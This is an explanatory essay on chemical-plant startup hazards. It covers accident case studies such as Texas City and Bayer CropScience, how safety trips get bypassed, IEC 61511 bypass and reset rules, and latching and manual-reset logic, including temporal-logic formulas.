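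In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl damaged the power supply outside LyondellBasell's plant in Channelview, Texas, and disrupted its water supply. The plant shut down on 8 July. Four days later, operators were restarting a fired heater similar to the one in the earlier example. Liquid should have circulated through all its tubes, but two valves that should have been closed were open, so part of the flow bypassed the heater. Some tubes reached 1,900°F and broke. About 630 pounds of benzene and 16,000 pounds of nitrogen entered the firebox, and the benzene caught fire. The damage came to $9.8 million.

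The company's investigation, on which the CSB relied, found several reasons for the valve errors. Radio messages were vague, and people were doing several jobs at once. They were stressed by the hurricane, felt rushed because of delays, and were carrying out an unfamiliar startup that the plant seldom needed. The CSB had warned after Katrina that a crisis could impair people's performance in this way.

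A company has some reason to emphasize a hurricane and human error over its own design decisions, so this account should be read with a little caution. But the investigation also found a design fault, which was that the heater's instruments did not protect it against low flow or high temperature during startup, when those conditions were most likely. LyondellBasell afterwards trained its operators on a startup simulator and added a trip that compares the temperature of each group of tubes with that of the combined liquid leaving the heater. A large difference indicates that too little liquid is flowing through some tubes, even if the combined temperature looks normal.

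The year before, a very similar accident had injured a worker at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. CSB (2025) describes a restart after an unplanned shutdown, a diversion of the flow, and a second shutdown and restart, this time of the heater itself. Then a tube ruptured. As at Channelview, an open valve had let liquid bypass the heater. EHS Daily Advisor (2025) adds that a blocked air supply to the burners had caused fuel to burn in the wrong part of the heater. The damage was about $350 million, and the unit stayed out of service for nearly a year, according to Chemical Engineering's *CSB Issues Final Investigation Report on 2023 Marathon Plant Fire*. Two companies made the same mistake with the same kind of equipment, which suggests that it is easy to leave a valve in the wrong position during a restart. The error would be harder to overlook in normal running,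 when a sudden drop in flow stands out against hours of steady readings.

### Pressure to recover production

A stopped unit earns no money, and everyone on site knows it. Each further check delays production by a measurable amount, while the accident it might prevent probably won't happen.

At Texas City, operators had reported before the startup that the level instrument was inaccurate. Supervisors decided the maintenance period was too short to repair it and planned to do so once the unit was running again. On 22 March, technicians were testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up. He then initialed the procedure to record the tests as complete. The alarm that failed to sound that night might have been one they had not tested. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had for years been too dirty to read.

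The shift directors' meeting had ended with the understanding that the unit would not start, because they believed the storage tanks were full, but nobody told the crew. Time pressure explains the untested alarms and the unrepaired instrument fairly well, but managers did not order a hurried startup that morning, and the start itself was due more to poor communication.

Reluctance to give up can also put pressure on a crew. At Augusta, the crew spent 25 minutes on the extruder, understandably trying to save a nearly complete startup, while plastic kept flowing into the tank. The CSB does not blame production pressure for this. The crew may simply have thought they were close to solving the problem.

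### More people near the equipment

Few people need to be outdoors when a plant is running normally. Maintenance, startup and troubleshooting bring many more outside, including some who are not involved with the unit that is starting.

All 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum that overflowed. BP had put the trailers there for maintenance on another unit. Twelve of the 20 people in one trailer died. None of the contractors was needed for the startup. BP's review procedure required someone to sign that everyone not needed for the startup had left the area, but the coordinator responsible did not know that the procedure applied, and nobody carried it out.

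Other tasks do need someone close by. At Martinez, the fire severely burned an employee near the heater, and the CSB criticized Marathon for not giving staff adequate guidance on when to shut the heater down remotely instead of exposing a worker. At Augusta, the three men had to stand at the tank to open it. The number of people an explosion kills depends largely on how many are near the equipment, though their presence doesn't make an explosion more likely in any of these cases.

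### Were these simply badly run plants?

A skeptic could argue that the plants in these accidents were badly run all along, and that startup only exposed their faults. If so, the remedy would be better management in general, and there would be little reason to treat a restart as a special danger.

Texas City is the strongest case for this view. The refinery had recorded 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion. BP had called for budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, and the training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. After the explosion, the US workplace safety regulator found 301 willful violations and imposed a $21 million fine. The refinery had two more serious accidents within months, one of them a pipe failure that caused $30 million in damage.

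The other plants had long-standing faults too. At Augusta, the catch tank had overfilled before, plastic had fouled its pressure relief device, and waste plastic had burst or caught fire several times without a thorough investigation. At Martinez, according to EHS Daily Advisor, Marathon had not made sure that the plant met its own standards before reopening it to make renewable diesel. Texas City and Augusta are not quite independent examples, since both belonged to Amoco until it merged with BP in the late 1990s.

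However, this evidence lacks a comparison group. The CSB looks for management failures after an accident and usually finds some, but its investigators would probably also find postponed repairs and outdated procedures at many plants that have never had an explosion. We therefore can't tell how much worse the plants with accidents were.

A more basic objection is that poor management alone should raise the accident rate in normal operation as well as in startup, so it cannot explain a difference between the two. Amoco compared the two at its own plants in 1996 and found incidents ten times as likely during startup. Differences between good and bad companies cannot account for this figure, because the same company managed the units in both conditions. The CSB does not explain how Amoco calculated the figure, so it may not be reliable, but this is the right kind of comparison.

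The skeptic is probably right that bad management does more damage during a startup. The dirty sight glass did no visible harm for years, until the operators needed a second way to check the level. But this happens because startup places demands on the plant that normal running does not. In the earlier formula for unchecked upsets, poor maintenance mainly raises the PFD, while startup mainly raises the frequency of demands. In 14 of the 19 Texas City startups, the level alarms went off 74 times, an average of more than five times per startup. If neglect made the protections ten times less reliable and startup made demands ten times more frequent, a neglected plant would have a hundred times as many unchecked upsets per hour in startup as a well-maintained plant has in normal running. The well-maintained plant would still have ten times as many in startup as in normal running.

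Management therefore seems to better explain which plants have these accidents than when they happen. Figures for startups at well-run plants alone would be a stronger test, but they don't appear to exist. When asked for general statistics on shutdowns or startups, Kerin said she knew of nobody who kept them.

### What would remain in a well-run plant

Good management could remove most of the danger to bystanders. At Texas City, moving the trailers would have saved most or all of the 15 lives even if everything else had gone wrong as it did. A few operators would still have to be near the equipment to work some burners and valves by hand.

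A company could also greatly ease staffing problems and time pressure by assigning a second operator, putting the two flows on one screen, and giving someone the authority to delay a startup without having to justify the lost production. The work would still be harder than steady running, because more things change at once and each change affects the others. Waiting would still cost money, and after a hurricane or a power failure the staff may be exhausted however well the company treats them.

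The physical causes would remain. A cold tower has to be heated, an empty one filled, and a vessel full of vapor cleared before anyone can open it. Engineers can provide instruments that cover the whole range of conditions and trips that work during startup, as LyondellBasell did after the fire, but the plant still has to pass through that range. Valves will sometimes leak even in a good plant, and reactions will continue in material that nobody knows is there.

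Stopping and starting also wears out the equipment. In August 2024, flammable vapor escaped through an eight-inch crack in a reactor at LyondellBasell's Houston refinery and caught fire. The CSB attributes the crack to sulfur corrosion combined with repeated stress as the metal expanded and contracted. The company counted more than 50 temperature cycles since 2011, with swings of over 200°F. The CSB's summary does not separate startups and shutdowns from other causes of those swings, but heating a reactor for startup and cooling it for shutdown would stress the metal in the same way. Even a flawless startup may therefore shorten the equipment's life, and the resulting failure can come years later, during normal operation.

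Good management would reduce the uncertainty after a trip but not eliminate it. A well-run plant would have a second method of checking the pressure in a vessel like the one at Augusta, and a rule against opening the vessel if neither method worked. But a trip can occur at any point in the process, and no procedure can describe every combination of levels, temperatures and half-finished reactions it might leave.

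Operators might get even less practice at restarting as plants improve, because a plant with reliable equipment and few spurious trips restarts less often. Simulators help, and both Texas City and Channelview lacked suitable simulator training before their accidents. But simulators are most useful for situations their designers thought to include, and the Augusta crew faced one that nobody at the plant had known was possible.

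## Bypassing a trip in order to start

A pump that runs without enough flow heats the liquid trapped inside it and can be damaged, so engineers often add a trip that stops the motor when the flow falls below a limit. While the pump is off, the flow is zero, so the trip keeps the motor off, and the flow cannot rise until the motor runs. The pump can start only if the trip is bypassed for a short time.

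The heater has the same problem at its burners. The trip on loss of flame holds the fuel valves closed, but there can be no flame until those valves open. The trip must therefore stay suspended during the main burner's short trial period. A trip on low fuel-gas pressure causes the same problem if its sensor is downstream of the closed valves.

Most trips don't have this problem. A cold, idle heater is far below its high-temperature limit, so that trip can stay active from the beginning. The trip on low liquid flow through the tubes doesn't prevent operators from lighting the heater either, because they can start the pump and get the liquid moving first. A trip makes starting impossible only when the stopped plant is already past the limit and only the action the trip forbids can bring it back. If another pump could establish the flow, for example, operators wouldn't need a bypass.

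### Reasons for a bypass

A bypass that gets a pump past its own low-flow trip is necessary, and the need for it ends once the liquid is flowing.

Maintenance also calls for a bypass, because a technician who tests the flow sensor while the pump is running has to keep the test from stopping the pump. The 2003 text of IEC 61511, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, requires facilities for such testing when the time between plant shutdowns is longer than the interval between tests. If the trip depends on one sensor and the test takes four hours a year, the bypass adds about 0.0005 to the trip's average PFD, which is a reasonable increase because testing finds hidden faults.

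People also bypass trips for convenience, because a trip keeps interrupting their work or because the equipment can't meet the condition the trip checks. Some bypasses are mistakes, which can happen when someone operates the wrong switch, or disables a trip for a good reason and forgets to restore it. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, recommends covers on switches to prevent accidental operation, and suggests considering locks on the covers, especially for bypass switches.

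The trip is equally disabled in all of these cases, so the logic cannot distinguish them. A necessary bypass can also become a mistake if nobody re-arms the trip once the pump is running normally.

### Automatic bypass and re-arming

Engineers can program the logic to suspend the low-flow trip at each start and restore it afterwards. Suppose the trip limit is 100 gallons a minute. With times chosen only for illustration, the sequence could run as follows:

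1. The operator presses the start button. The logic checks the permissives, such as an open valve on the pump's inlet, and suspends the low-flow trip alone. The emergency stop and the other trips stay active.
2. The motor starts, and a 30-second timer starts with it.
3. The flow has to reach 100 gallons a minute before the 30 seconds are up. If it doesn't, the logic stops the pump.
4. The flow then has to stay above the limit for ten seconds without a break. If it dips, the ten seconds begin again.
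5. The logic re-arms the trip. From then on, a flow below the limit stops the pump in the usual way.

The ten-second hold is needed because flow is often unsteady while a pump fills its pipes. If the logic re-armed the trip as soon as the flow reached the limit, the next dip would stop the pump and the operator would have to start it again. But a flow that hovered around the limit could restart the ten seconds indefinitely, so the sequence also needs a deadline. At 45 seconds, say, the logic re-arms the trip whatever the flow is, and the pump stops if the flow is still too low.

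Whether this leaves the pump unprotected depends on the process safety time. If the pump can run for two minutes without flow before it suffers damage, a stop at 45 seconds still protects it. If it can survive only 20 seconds, the designer has to shorten the timer or find another way to detect the problem, such as measuring the power the motor draws.

Repeated start attempts can defeat a well-chosen timer. If an operator presses the start button five times in a row with the valve closed, the pump runs without flow for several minutes in total, with little time to cool between attempts. The logic can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or enforcing a wait between them. On the heater, each failed attempt to light the burner can leave gas in the firebox, so the firebox needs another purge before the next attempt.

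The sequence also depends on an accurate reading from the flow sensor. If the sensor has stuck at 150 gallons a minute, the logic will re-arm the trip on schedule, but the trip won't respond to a loss of flow. A start is a good time to catch this fault, because the reading should be near zero before the motor runs. If it isn't, the logic can block the start.

### Manual bypass

With a manual bypass, a person disables the trip, and it stays disabled until someone restores it. This suits jobs whose length is hard to predict, such as replacing a sensor, and its controls are mostly administrative.

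Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override*, from a trade website, divides responsibility for a bypass among three people under a permit system. A maintenance engineer proposes the bypass, lists the signals or final elements it will affect, and describes the substitute protection. Someone from operations checks that the reduced protection is acceptable in the plant's current condition and agrees to any limits on how the plant runs. A safety engineer checks for unintended effects. If the substitute measures can't make the risk acceptable, they should find another way to do the work instead of using the bypass.

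The permit needs an expiry time, and someone has to confirm at the end that the trip is active again. This confirmation is the step most likely to be missed. Several people have a reason to ask for the bypass, because they can't do the job without it, but once the job is over, nobody is waiting for the trip to be restored, and the plant runs just as well without it. A shift change makes a missed confirmation more likely if the person who applied the bypass goes home and the next crew doesn't know about it.

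An alarm that repeats while the bypass is active helps keep the crew from forgetting to remove it. A timer on the manual switch can also re-arm the trip when the permit expires, though an unexpected re-arm in the middle of a repair can cause a spurious trip. A warning some minutes beforehand would give the crew a chance to finish or ask for an extension.

The main advantage of the manual method is that someone has to consider the plant's condition that day. An automatic sequence suspends the trip even if the operators have noticed something odd, but it suspends only one trip, for seconds, and restores it without anyone having to remember.

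### The risk during a bypass

When a plant spends time in several modes with different demands and different protection, the earlier formula for unchecked upsets becomes a sum over the modes:

hazard frequency = sum over modes of (fraction of time × demand rate × PFD)

As an illustration, suppose a plant runs normally for 99.5% of the year, with one demand every ten years and a PFD of 0.005. It spends the other 0.5%, about 44 hours, starting up. During startup, demands arrive ten times as often, at a rate of one per year of startup time.

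| Mode | Fraction of time | Demands per year | PFD | Hazards per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Startup with the trip bypassed | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Startup with the trip active | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |

With the trip bypassed throughout startup, those 44 hours carry ten times as much risk as the rest of the year, so each hour of startup is 2,000 times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. More frequent demands account for a factor of 10, and the bypass accounts for the other factor of 200. If the trip stayed active, the startup risk would be small even though demands would be just as frequent.

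The bypass also reduces the trip's effective performance from its rated SIL 2 to SIL 1. Over the whole year, the plant has about 0.1045 demands and 0.0055 hazards, so the trip fails in about 5% of demands.

Substitute protection can recover part of the loss. If an operator watches the flow throughout the startup and would miss one demand in ten, the startup hazard falls from 0.005 to 0.0005 a year, about the same as in normal running. But to match the trip, the operator could miss no more than one demand in 200, which is a lot to expect of someone also handling the rest of the startup.

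Demands on the trip are rarer in normal running than during startup, which makes a forgotten bypass look less dangerous, but it lasts longer. In this example, a forgotten bypass adds as much risk in 18 days as the whole startup did. If it stays for a year, the plant can expect an unchecked upset about once in ten years, instead of once in 2,000.

Even a short automatic bypass can be risky, because demands on a low-flow trip aren't spread evenly over the startup. If someone has left a valve closed, the pump has no flow from its first second, when the trip is off. An estimate that assumes evenly spread demands therefore understates the risk. For example, ten starts a year with a one-minute bypass each come to ten minutes, which at one demand per year of startup time gives a risk of only about 0.00002 a year.

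It is better to count starts. If one start in 100 has a closed valve, ten starts a year produce 0.1 demands a year during the bypass. Without the rule that stops the pump after 30 seconds, all of those demands go unchecked. With the rule, and a PFD of 0.005 for the timed stop, only 0.0005 a year go unchecked. Most of the risk reduction therefore comes from the stop at the end of the timer, and a short bypass without it would do little good.

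### What IEC 61511 requires

The 2003 text of the standard, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, allows bypasses, with rules meant to keep them rare, visible and temporary. The designer has to state in the system's safety requirements how people or logic will clear each bypass, and should minimize the need to bypass the system while the plant is running. Bypass switches need key locks or passwords, and a bypass should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. The operator must also learn of an active bypass through "an alarm and/or operating procedure". A written procedure alone can therefore satisfy the rule, which seems too weak for a bypass that might last longer than a shift.

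The standard also restricts "forcing", where an engineer replaces a real signal in the software with a fixed value. A forced flow reading of 150 gallons a minute disables a low-flow trip as effectively as a bypass switch does, and is harder to notice. The standard prohibits forcing while the system is in service unless procedures and access controls support it, and requires an announcement or alarm when anyone does it.

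Before a new safety system enters service, the company has to test that its startup overrides work. It then has to return every bypass to its normal position and remove all forced values before the hazard is present. Operators need training in what each bypass switch does and when to use it.

When a test finds a dangerous fault in a part that has no backup, and the company keeps the plant running during the repair, the 2003 text of the standard requires substitute measures that reduce risk at least as much as the healthy system would. If the repair takes longer than the designer assumed, the company must bring the process to a safe state. For testing and maintenance bypasses in general, the text requires only that procedures specify additional protective steps, and it doesn't set how much protection they must provide. People sometimes summarize the standard as requiring substitutes that match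 the missing trip's risk reduction, without limiting that rule to the first case.

The 2016 edition covers bypasses more directly. According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, clause 16.2.3 requires compensating measures that "ensure continued safety" while a bypass for repair or testing disables or degrades the system. Those measures come with operating limits, including limits on duration. Operators must have instructions for what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and must know the maximum time allowed. In this wording, the clause does not require the measures to match the missing trip numerically, though a company would need some estimate of risk to show that safety had continued.

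A Kenexis podcast episode on clauses 11.8.4 to 11.8.6 states the time limit bluntly: "You cannot leave a device in bypass forever." In another episode, on startup and restart requirements, Kenexis argues that bypass authorizations belong in software that operators use every day, not in documents that the instrument department keeps. Kenexis sells such software, but the point is sensible because a time limit is of little use if operators can't find it.

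The clause on compensating measures mentions repair and testing but not startup, so a startup bypass depends more on the original design, when engineers have to decide which protections the plant needs in each operating mode. The 2003 text already required this decision and noted that startup may need additional safety functions.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded during a restart at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The main account is the CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

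The plant made methomyl, an insecticide that gives off heat when it decomposes. A 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater destroyed the methomyl left in a waste stream so that the plant could burn the liquid as boiler fuel. The waste normally contained up to about 22% methomyl. It flowed slowly into a large volume of solvent at 135°C, hot enough for the methomyl to decompose as fast as it arrived. In a cold vessel, the methomyl would accumulate, and once it became warm enough, all of it could decompose at once.

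Three permissives, which the CSB calls interlocks, kept the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was low enough, and its contents were circulating. The operators should not have needed to bypass any of them, because they could fill the vessel with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it before opening the feed valve.

However, the heater was too weak to satisfy the temperature permissive. The original design called for only 85°C. When engineers found that the reaction needed 135°C, they added a heater, but several operators said it could reach only about 130°C. During startups, some operators therefore bypassed the permissive and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target. Heat from the first methomyl to decompose then warmed the solvent the rest of the way.

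The workaround had not caused an explosion before because the vessel already contained plenty of solvent that was nearly hot enough. But the bypass removed the temperature limit altogether rather than lowering it by ten degrees, so the valve would have opened even if the vessel had been cold and empty.

Bayer had chances to discover this. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators recommended revising the bypass procedures to cover temporary bypasses during startup. A Bayer team that reviewed the unit's hazards in 2005 assumed that the permissives would be active in every mode of operation. The team noticed that operators could change the control system's settings without authorization but made no recommendation about it.

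In the summer of 2008, Bayer replaced the vessel and installed a new control system. The methomyl operators received little formal training on it, and their written procedure was an unapproved draft that lacked details of the new system. Many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week. Managers had set no deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running low.

During the restart, a missing valve and a broken one upset the solvent balance, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. The operators found no crystals in the centrifuge and concluded that the unit was not yet making methomyl. Laboratory results already showed that it was, but the staff did not review them. The methomyl was passing into the waste stream, where its concentration rose as high as 40%.

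High liquid levels also kept tripping the centrifuge. The operators bypassed that trip too, using a control screen where a supervisor was still logged in. The CSB found that supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems they considered troublesome during startup, which defeated the new system's password protection.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve by hand and waste began flowing into the nearly empty residue treater. Nobody had filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. The operators had bypassed the temperature permissive, as some of them were used to doing. The programmers who worked on the new control system had also left the circulation permissive bypassed.

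The night crew did not tell the day crew that the feed had started, so the day crew did not take the required sample from the vessel. By 6:14 p.m., when an operator started the circulation pump, the vessel held about 1,300 gallons at 60 to 65°C. The temperature soon began to climb. The heat was coming from the methomyl and another chemical in the waste. A valve in the heater's steam line was closed, but an instrument indicated that steam was flowing, and the control-room operator thought the heater was working.

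At 10:25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent, which had been a common problem with the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to check. The vessel exploded at 10:33 as they approached. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Eight other people needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

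The 5,700-pound vessel tore loose and flew into the production unit. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood about 70 feet away in another direction. The CSB concluded that if the vessel had flown that way and struck the tank's protective shield near the top, it might have caused a release.

The CSB considered the temperature and circulation permissives the most important protection against a buildup of methomyl. If the temperature permissive had been active, the feed valve would have stayed shut, because no steam was reaching the heater and the vessel would have stayed too cold. Someone would probably have gone to find out why. The permissives would have prevented this accident, but they might not have prevented every possible accident that night, because a properly heated vessel might not have coped with waste containing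 nearly twice the usual concentration of methomyl.

The sources disagree on whether managers knew about the bypassing. The final report states that they were too far removed from the work to be aware of it. But *CSB report on Bayer CropScience* (2011), a blog post, quotes the CSB's news release about that report as saying that operators had bypassed the permissive in earlier runs "with managers' knowledge". The earlier *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* says management had long known that the heater was too small. Perhaps supervisors knew about the bypassing and senior managers did not. Either way, managers who knew about the heater had good reason to ask how operators were starting the unit.

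### Does automation make bypassing seem normal?

An engineer might object to automatic bypasses because they suspend a safety function at every start without anyone having to ask permission or explain why the bypass is necessary. Operators may come to think of the trip as optional, and if starts begin to fail because the flow builds too slowly, someone may lengthen the timer instead of repairing the pump.

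Bayer is an example of this danger. In its preliminary findings, the CSB called the early feeding of methomyl a "normalized practice" outside the written procedures. Operators had to bypass the permissive deliberately, by hand, each time, but the bypass still became routine, and the password did not make anyone reconsider.

Advocates of automation usually reply that people forget to remove manual bypasses. At Bayer, for example, the programmers disabled the circulation permissive and did not restore it. The CSB does not explain why they disabled it, though testing seems likely. The missing check was the one described in IEC 61511, which calls for returning every bypass to normal before the hazard is present. However, Bayer had classed this permissive as an operating control, not a safety function, so a check limited to safety functions might have overlooked it.

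This one accident does not show how often people forget manual bypasses or how often automatic ones fail. Automatic logic can also be faulty. During the same upgrade at Bayer, an undocumented programming change caused the temperature controller to stop all circulation when it switched from heating to cooling. The CSB concluded that this did not cause the explosion, but a similar mistake in a bypass timer could leave a trip disabled after every start, with no sign of trouble until the trip was needed.

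An automatic re-arm can also be triggered by a dangerous condition that produces the expected reading. Suppose Bayer had automated its workaround, with logic that suspended the temperature permissive and restored it when the vessel reached 135°C. The vessel did reach 135°C that night, but a runaway reaction had heated it. The logic would have recorded a successful start a few minutes before the explosion. A time limit on the suspension would have been more useful, since the vessel stayed cold for more than 14 hours after the feed began.

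Automation seems better for a bypass that is truly necessary, short and the same at every start, such as the bypass of the pump's low-flow trip, provided that someone tests the timer and reviews how long the starts take. A manual bypass with an alarm and an expiry time is better suited to repairs and unusual conditions, because someone needs to judge whether the plant is fit to run without the trip. Neither method is suitable for troubleshooting a startup that is going wrong. The CSB's digest on startups and shutdowns says that people must not bypass critical safety devices for that purpose.

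A company also should not automate a bypass that exists only because its equipment is inadequate. At Bayer, automating the bypass would have officially approved the workaround and removed the last reason to install a larger heater.

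## Why a trip stays in force until someone resets it

A trip on low flow keeps a stopped pump stopped, because the flow stays at zero. The heater's trip on high fuel-gas pressure removes the condition that triggered it, because closing the shutoff valves brings the pressure downstream of them below the limit. If the logic responded only to the current pressure, it would reopen the valves within moments and let gas into a hot firebox with no flame.

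Engineers use a latch to keep the trip in force after the reading has returned to normal, until a reset releases it.

### The rule and its exception

Clause 11.2.7 of IEC 61511-1 requires that once a safety instrumented system has put the process in a safe state, it "shall remain in the safe state until a ...", unless the safety requirements specification, the document that sets out what each safety function must do, directs otherwise. This wording is from the 2003 text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints. The 2016 edition keeps the rule and the exception, and only clarifies that "the process" must remain in the safe state, where the older text has an ambiguous "it".

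The manual reset comes from the guidance in the standard's second part, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003). Neither version of the clause mentions it. According to the guidance, the clause addresses the hazard of a system that restarts the process as soon as the trip condition is corrected. Under the guidance, designers should analyse how to reset each function, and a restart should "normally" be possible only after an operator acts manually.

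Much of the practical detail below comes from an episode of the Kenexis podcast in which Ed Marszal reads the current clause aloud and discusses it. This is one practitioner's account and reflects his training in oil refineries. He thinks a designer has to provide a manual reset if the specification doesn't mention resets. He also thinks bad specifications outnumber good ones, so designers may often face this situation. The 2003 text does require the specification to cover resets, so any decision to use an automatic reset should be written down.

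Some equipment standards are stricter. *ČSN EN ISO 13577-4* (2023), the Czech edition of the international standard on furnace protection, requires a manual reset after a lockout, and only after someone has fixed the fault, according to its entry in the Czech database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh. It allows an exception for companies that design the protection under the full functional safety standards, with their own risk assessment.

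ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety controls of machines such as presses and robots, requires that after a safeguard stops a machine, the stop stays in force until conditions are safe for restarting. If the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, a person must perform it deliberately, using a separate device. The reset works only if all safety functions and safeguards are working. It must not set anything in motion, and only allows the controls to accept a separate start command. These rules are in clause 5.2.2 of the 2015 edition, which became 5.2.2.3 in the next edition, according to a comparison table in IBF's *New Standard EN ISO 13849-1:2023*.

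The reset also has to take effect when the person releases the button, which programmers call a falling edge. The help pages of PLCnext, a platform for industrial controllers, list this as a requirement for a reset function. If the logic responded to a pressed button instead, someone could tape the button down and cancel every later trip as it occurred.

### The argument for a manual reset

Many trips remove the signal that caused them. Suppose the heater's regulator has stuck open, the flame has gone out, and an unlatched trip repeatedly opens the valves for three seconds and shuts them for seven. The firebox then receives nearly a third of its usual gas supply with nothing burning it. A trip on loss of flame would end the cycle, but the heater would then depend on that trip alone. An emergency stop button that springs back has the same problem, because its signal ends when the operator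 lets go.

The logic could also stop rapid cycling without a latch, by waiting ten minutes before reopening the valves. But the regulator might still be broken then, and the pressure reading can't show whether anyone has repaired it. However long the logic waits, the downstream pressure is low while the valves are shut, whether or not the regulator works.

The heater may not be ready to start even after the cause of the trip is gone. The trip limit sets a condition for continuing to run, but a start also requires a firebox free of unburned gas. Logic can handle much of this by running a purge and checking permissives.

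Someone may also be at the equipment, with a hand on a valve or an arm inside a machine. A trip makes this more likely because workers go out to find out what happened. ISO 13849-1 therefore places the reset device outside the danger zone, where the person using it has a good view of the zone. If part of the zone is out of sight, one solution is to use two devices. A person presses the first inside the zone, then walks out through the part that can't be seen from outside and presses the second within a limited time.

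These points support a latch on almost any trip, but they support a manual reset only where a person can get information that the trip logic lacks. Few plants have sensors that can detect whether a technician has repaired a regulator or whether someone is standing beside a burner, so someone usually has to look. The case for a manual reset is weaker where instruments can provide the missing information or where it hardly matters.

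### Restarting the heater

Marszal describes a typical restart of a fired heater. Operators in the control room and outside first find out whether the gas pressure really went high and, if so, why. Someone then has to repair the regulator if it stuck, or the sensor if its reading was wrong and the trip was spurious.

The operators then confirm that all the fuel valves are shut. Indicator lamps can mislead them, because an unlit lamp might mean that a valve is shut or that the bulb has failed. Marszal suggests a button that tests the bulbs, or a pair of lamps of which one is always lit. Colors can mislead too. He reads a green lamp on a pump as "running", but people from the power industry may expect red for energized equipment.

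Next, a fan or a jet of steam purges the firebox for a set time. If the incoming air mixes perfectly with the gas, the concentration *c* after *n* firebox volumes of air is

c = c₀ × e⁻ⁿ

where *c₀* is the starting concentration and *e* is about 2.718. A firebox that starts at 20% gas is down to about 0.13% after five volumes, far below the 5% or so at which natural gas can burn in air. With a firebox of 100 cubic meters and a fan that moves 50 cubic meters a minute, five volumes take ten minutes. Real mixing is worse, since gas can linger in corners. A firebox that starts with too much gas to burn also passes through the flammable range during the purge, possibly next to hot brickwork.

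Marszal says some operators restart heaters without purging them, which he doesn't condone. When a trip interrupts production, it is tempting to skip the ten-minute purge, especially if a quick restart would keep the downstream units running.

After the purge, the operators bring fuel gas up to the shutoff valves and check the permissives. For example, the supply pressure has to be above the low-pressure trip limit, or the heater would trip again at once. All other trip signals also have to be clear.

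They reset the final elements only after this, usually one at a time. On a manually operated heater, they first close the vent between the two shutoff valves, because gas would otherwise escape through it. They then open the shutoff valves, which lets gas flow as far as the burner valve. Finally, an operator at the heater opens the burner valve, lights the burner and checks that it stays lit.

Although simpler, a single reset would move all the final elements at once, which Marszal says is rarely what people want. After a runaway reaction, for example, operators might first close the valve that released the reactor's pressure, then start the flow through the reactor, and only then light the heater that feeds it.

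In practice, "reset" can mean several different actions. On many valves, the reset itself moves the valve. On the manual heater, this doesn't let gas into the firebox, because the burner valve is still shut. For refinery pumps, a control-room operator usually resets the logic, and then someone outside presses the start button. On an automated heater, one button labelled "start" may release the trip and run the whole sequence. IEC 61511 permits this, but the combined button removes the pause that ISO 13849-1 requires between reset and start.

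### The restart as a state machine

A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The table shows a simplified one for a heater with separate reset and start buttons.

| State | Can fuel enter the firebox? | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Yes | A trip occurs | Tripped |
| Tripped | No | Fuel valves confirmed shut, purge begins | Purging |
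| Purging | No | Purge time completed | Purged |
| Purged | No | A person resets, with all trip signals clear | Ready |
| Ready | No | A separate start command, with permissives met | Lighting |
| Lighting | Yes, for 10 to 15 seconds | Flame detected | Running |

The heater returns to Tripped after a trip in any state, a loss of air during the purge, or a failure to light within the trial period. It can go from Tripped to Running only after a reset, and a normal pressure reading does not move it forward.

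Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time, can express the rule exactly. Let *trip* mean that a trip occurs, *halted* that no fuel can enter the firebox, and *reset* that the logic accepts a reset. The rule is

G (trip → (halted W reset))

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if this, then that". W is called "weak until", so *halted W reset* is true if the process stays halted until a reset, or forever if no reset comes. The whole formula means that whenever a trip occurs, the process stays halted unless and until a reset occurs.

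Logicians also use a stronger "until", written U, which requires the reset to happen eventually. It would be wrong here because the owners would have to restart the heater, even though they might prefer to scrap it.

An unlatched trip obeys a different formula, with *normal* meaning that the pressure is below its limit:

G (trip → (halted W normal))

This formula allows the cycling, because closing the valves is enough to make *normal* true.

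The formula for the latched trip still has a loophole. If *reset* is already true when the trip occurs, the condition is satisfied at once, and the process never has to halt. That is the taped-down button again. The remedy is to treat a reset as a momentary event and to refuse it while the trip signal is present:

G (reset → not trip)

A third formula separates the reset from the start:

G (reset → (halted W start))

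After a reset, the process stays halted until a start command, which may never come. Engineers can use software to check formulas like these against every path through the state machine, including unlikely ones such as a second trip between the reset and the start. But all three formulas still hold if an operator presses reset every time the heater trips without finding out why.

### How manual resets fail

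Some plants put the latch on the valve itself. A small solenoid valve supplies the air that holds each shutoff valve open. When the logic cuts the current, the solenoid valve releases the air and the shutoff valve closes. A latching solenoid valve then stays in that position until someone lifts a handle.

Marszal says operators have bent coat hangers to hook over a pipe and hold the handle up. This keeps the shutoff valve open even when the logic commands it to close. The operators may only have wanted to avoid walking out to the valve after each trip, but the hanger disables the trip as well as the latch.

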